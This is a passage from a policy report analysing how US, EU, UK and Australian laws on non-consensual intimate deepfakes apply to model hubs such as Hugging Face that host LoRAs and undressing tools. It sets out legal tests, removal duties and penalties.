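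Hubs could also publish how many models they remove, why, and how long each had been up. In the letter, Hassan asks Hugging Face how many tools it has identified as capable of making NCII and how many it has removed. Outsiders would learn more from those two numbers than from a fall in the number of suspicious tags.

### What the law requires of a hub

Lawmakers mostly wrote their rules for images and for companies that sell tools. Hubs distribute files that people can use to make images, so it is often unclear how the rules apply to hubs. The next table is a rough guide to three things a hub might host. It is based on the laws' wording because there are hardly any court decisions yet.

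| Law | A sexual deepfake on a model's page | A LoRA made for sexual deepfakes | A hosted undressing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered only for images that someone publishes |
| EU AI Act's ban | Covers making it, not hosting it | Unclear | Probably covered |
| EU Digital Services Act | Covered if the image is illegal | Covered if distributing the file is illegal | Covered if the tool is illegal |

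The **Take It Down Act**, a US law that President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The test is whether the content is an intimate image and whether that person agreed to its publication. A file of weights isn't an image, so a victim could probably use the Act to remove the sample pictures from a LoRA's page but not the LoRA itself.

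Shultz criticises this kind of law because it applies only after someone has made an image and someone else has found it. In the same audit, politicians in countries with laws against deepfakes were no less exposed than politicians elsewhere. Shultz blames weak enforcement. Another possible reason is that people can make and post the images from any country, so a national law may deter offenders at home but do little to protect the politicians there.

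Most US states have their own laws. Ding and colleagues note that several have a problem like the Arkansas Act's, because they make it a crime to create an intimate deepfake but don't make clear who counts as the creator.

**The EU's ban.** The European Union amended its AI Act in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the new ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate CSAM, and systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists three ways to break it:

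- putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such material
- putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it
- using a system to make it

The EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content has two tests. The first is whether a system is intended to produce such content. The second is whether it can produce such content and lacks a precaution against it, so a general-purpose image editor can break the law even if nobody built it for abuse. Yokota (2026) explains in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* that consent must be explicit and specific to the image. Posting a holiday photograph doesn't count as consent to a nude version, and labelling the result as fictional makes no difference.

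The ban applies to AI systems of any kind. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from its bans. Stan reports the criticism that the ban will miss its target because the tools are on Hugging Face and don't have to be apps, which is too pessimistic about hosted tools. The criticism is stronger for LoRAs, because the Act distinguishes a complete system from a model that is only one component of it, and a LoRA is only an add-on to a model. It is also unclear whether the hub or the uploader has put a tool on the market.

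Guidelines could settle some of this, but they are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models, and want companies that host such tools to be required to check for abuse.

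**The Digital Services Act**, an older EU law, governs how platforms handle illegal content of every kind. A host is generally not liable for what its users upload until it knows that something is illegal, and then it has to act promptly. It must let people report content and must give uploaders reasons when it removes something. Because liability depends on what the hub knew, a precise report from a victim, with the address of the file, puts it under much more pressure than a newspaper's estimate that 5,000 such files exist.

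The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removal, as Shultz and colleagues point out, and its strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, although most sexual deepfakes are on small sites. On the day the AI Act's ban took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. It announced no such request to a model hub, even though France's commissioner for children had referred Hugging Face to the Commission in July.

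**UK offences.** The UK has gone furthest in making tools themselves illegal. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" to create CSAM. This is also a purpose test, and it fits derived models well because it would cover a LoRA trained for that purpose but not the general base model under it. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban tools for undressing adults.

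Separate UK rules cover the images. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. Shultz and colleagues also list a 48-hour deadline for removing non-consensual intimate images (NCII) among the UK's newly enacted rules as of October 2026. UK offences often take effect months after Parliament passes them, so a hub has to check when each one starts.

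Australia can act against a hub without deciding what counts as a tool or a creator. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, announced in November 2025 that Hugging Face had changed its terms and now has to enforce them whenever it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or its own checks. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Under that rule, removing one model but leaving up others that break the same term could itself be an offence if the hub knew about them.
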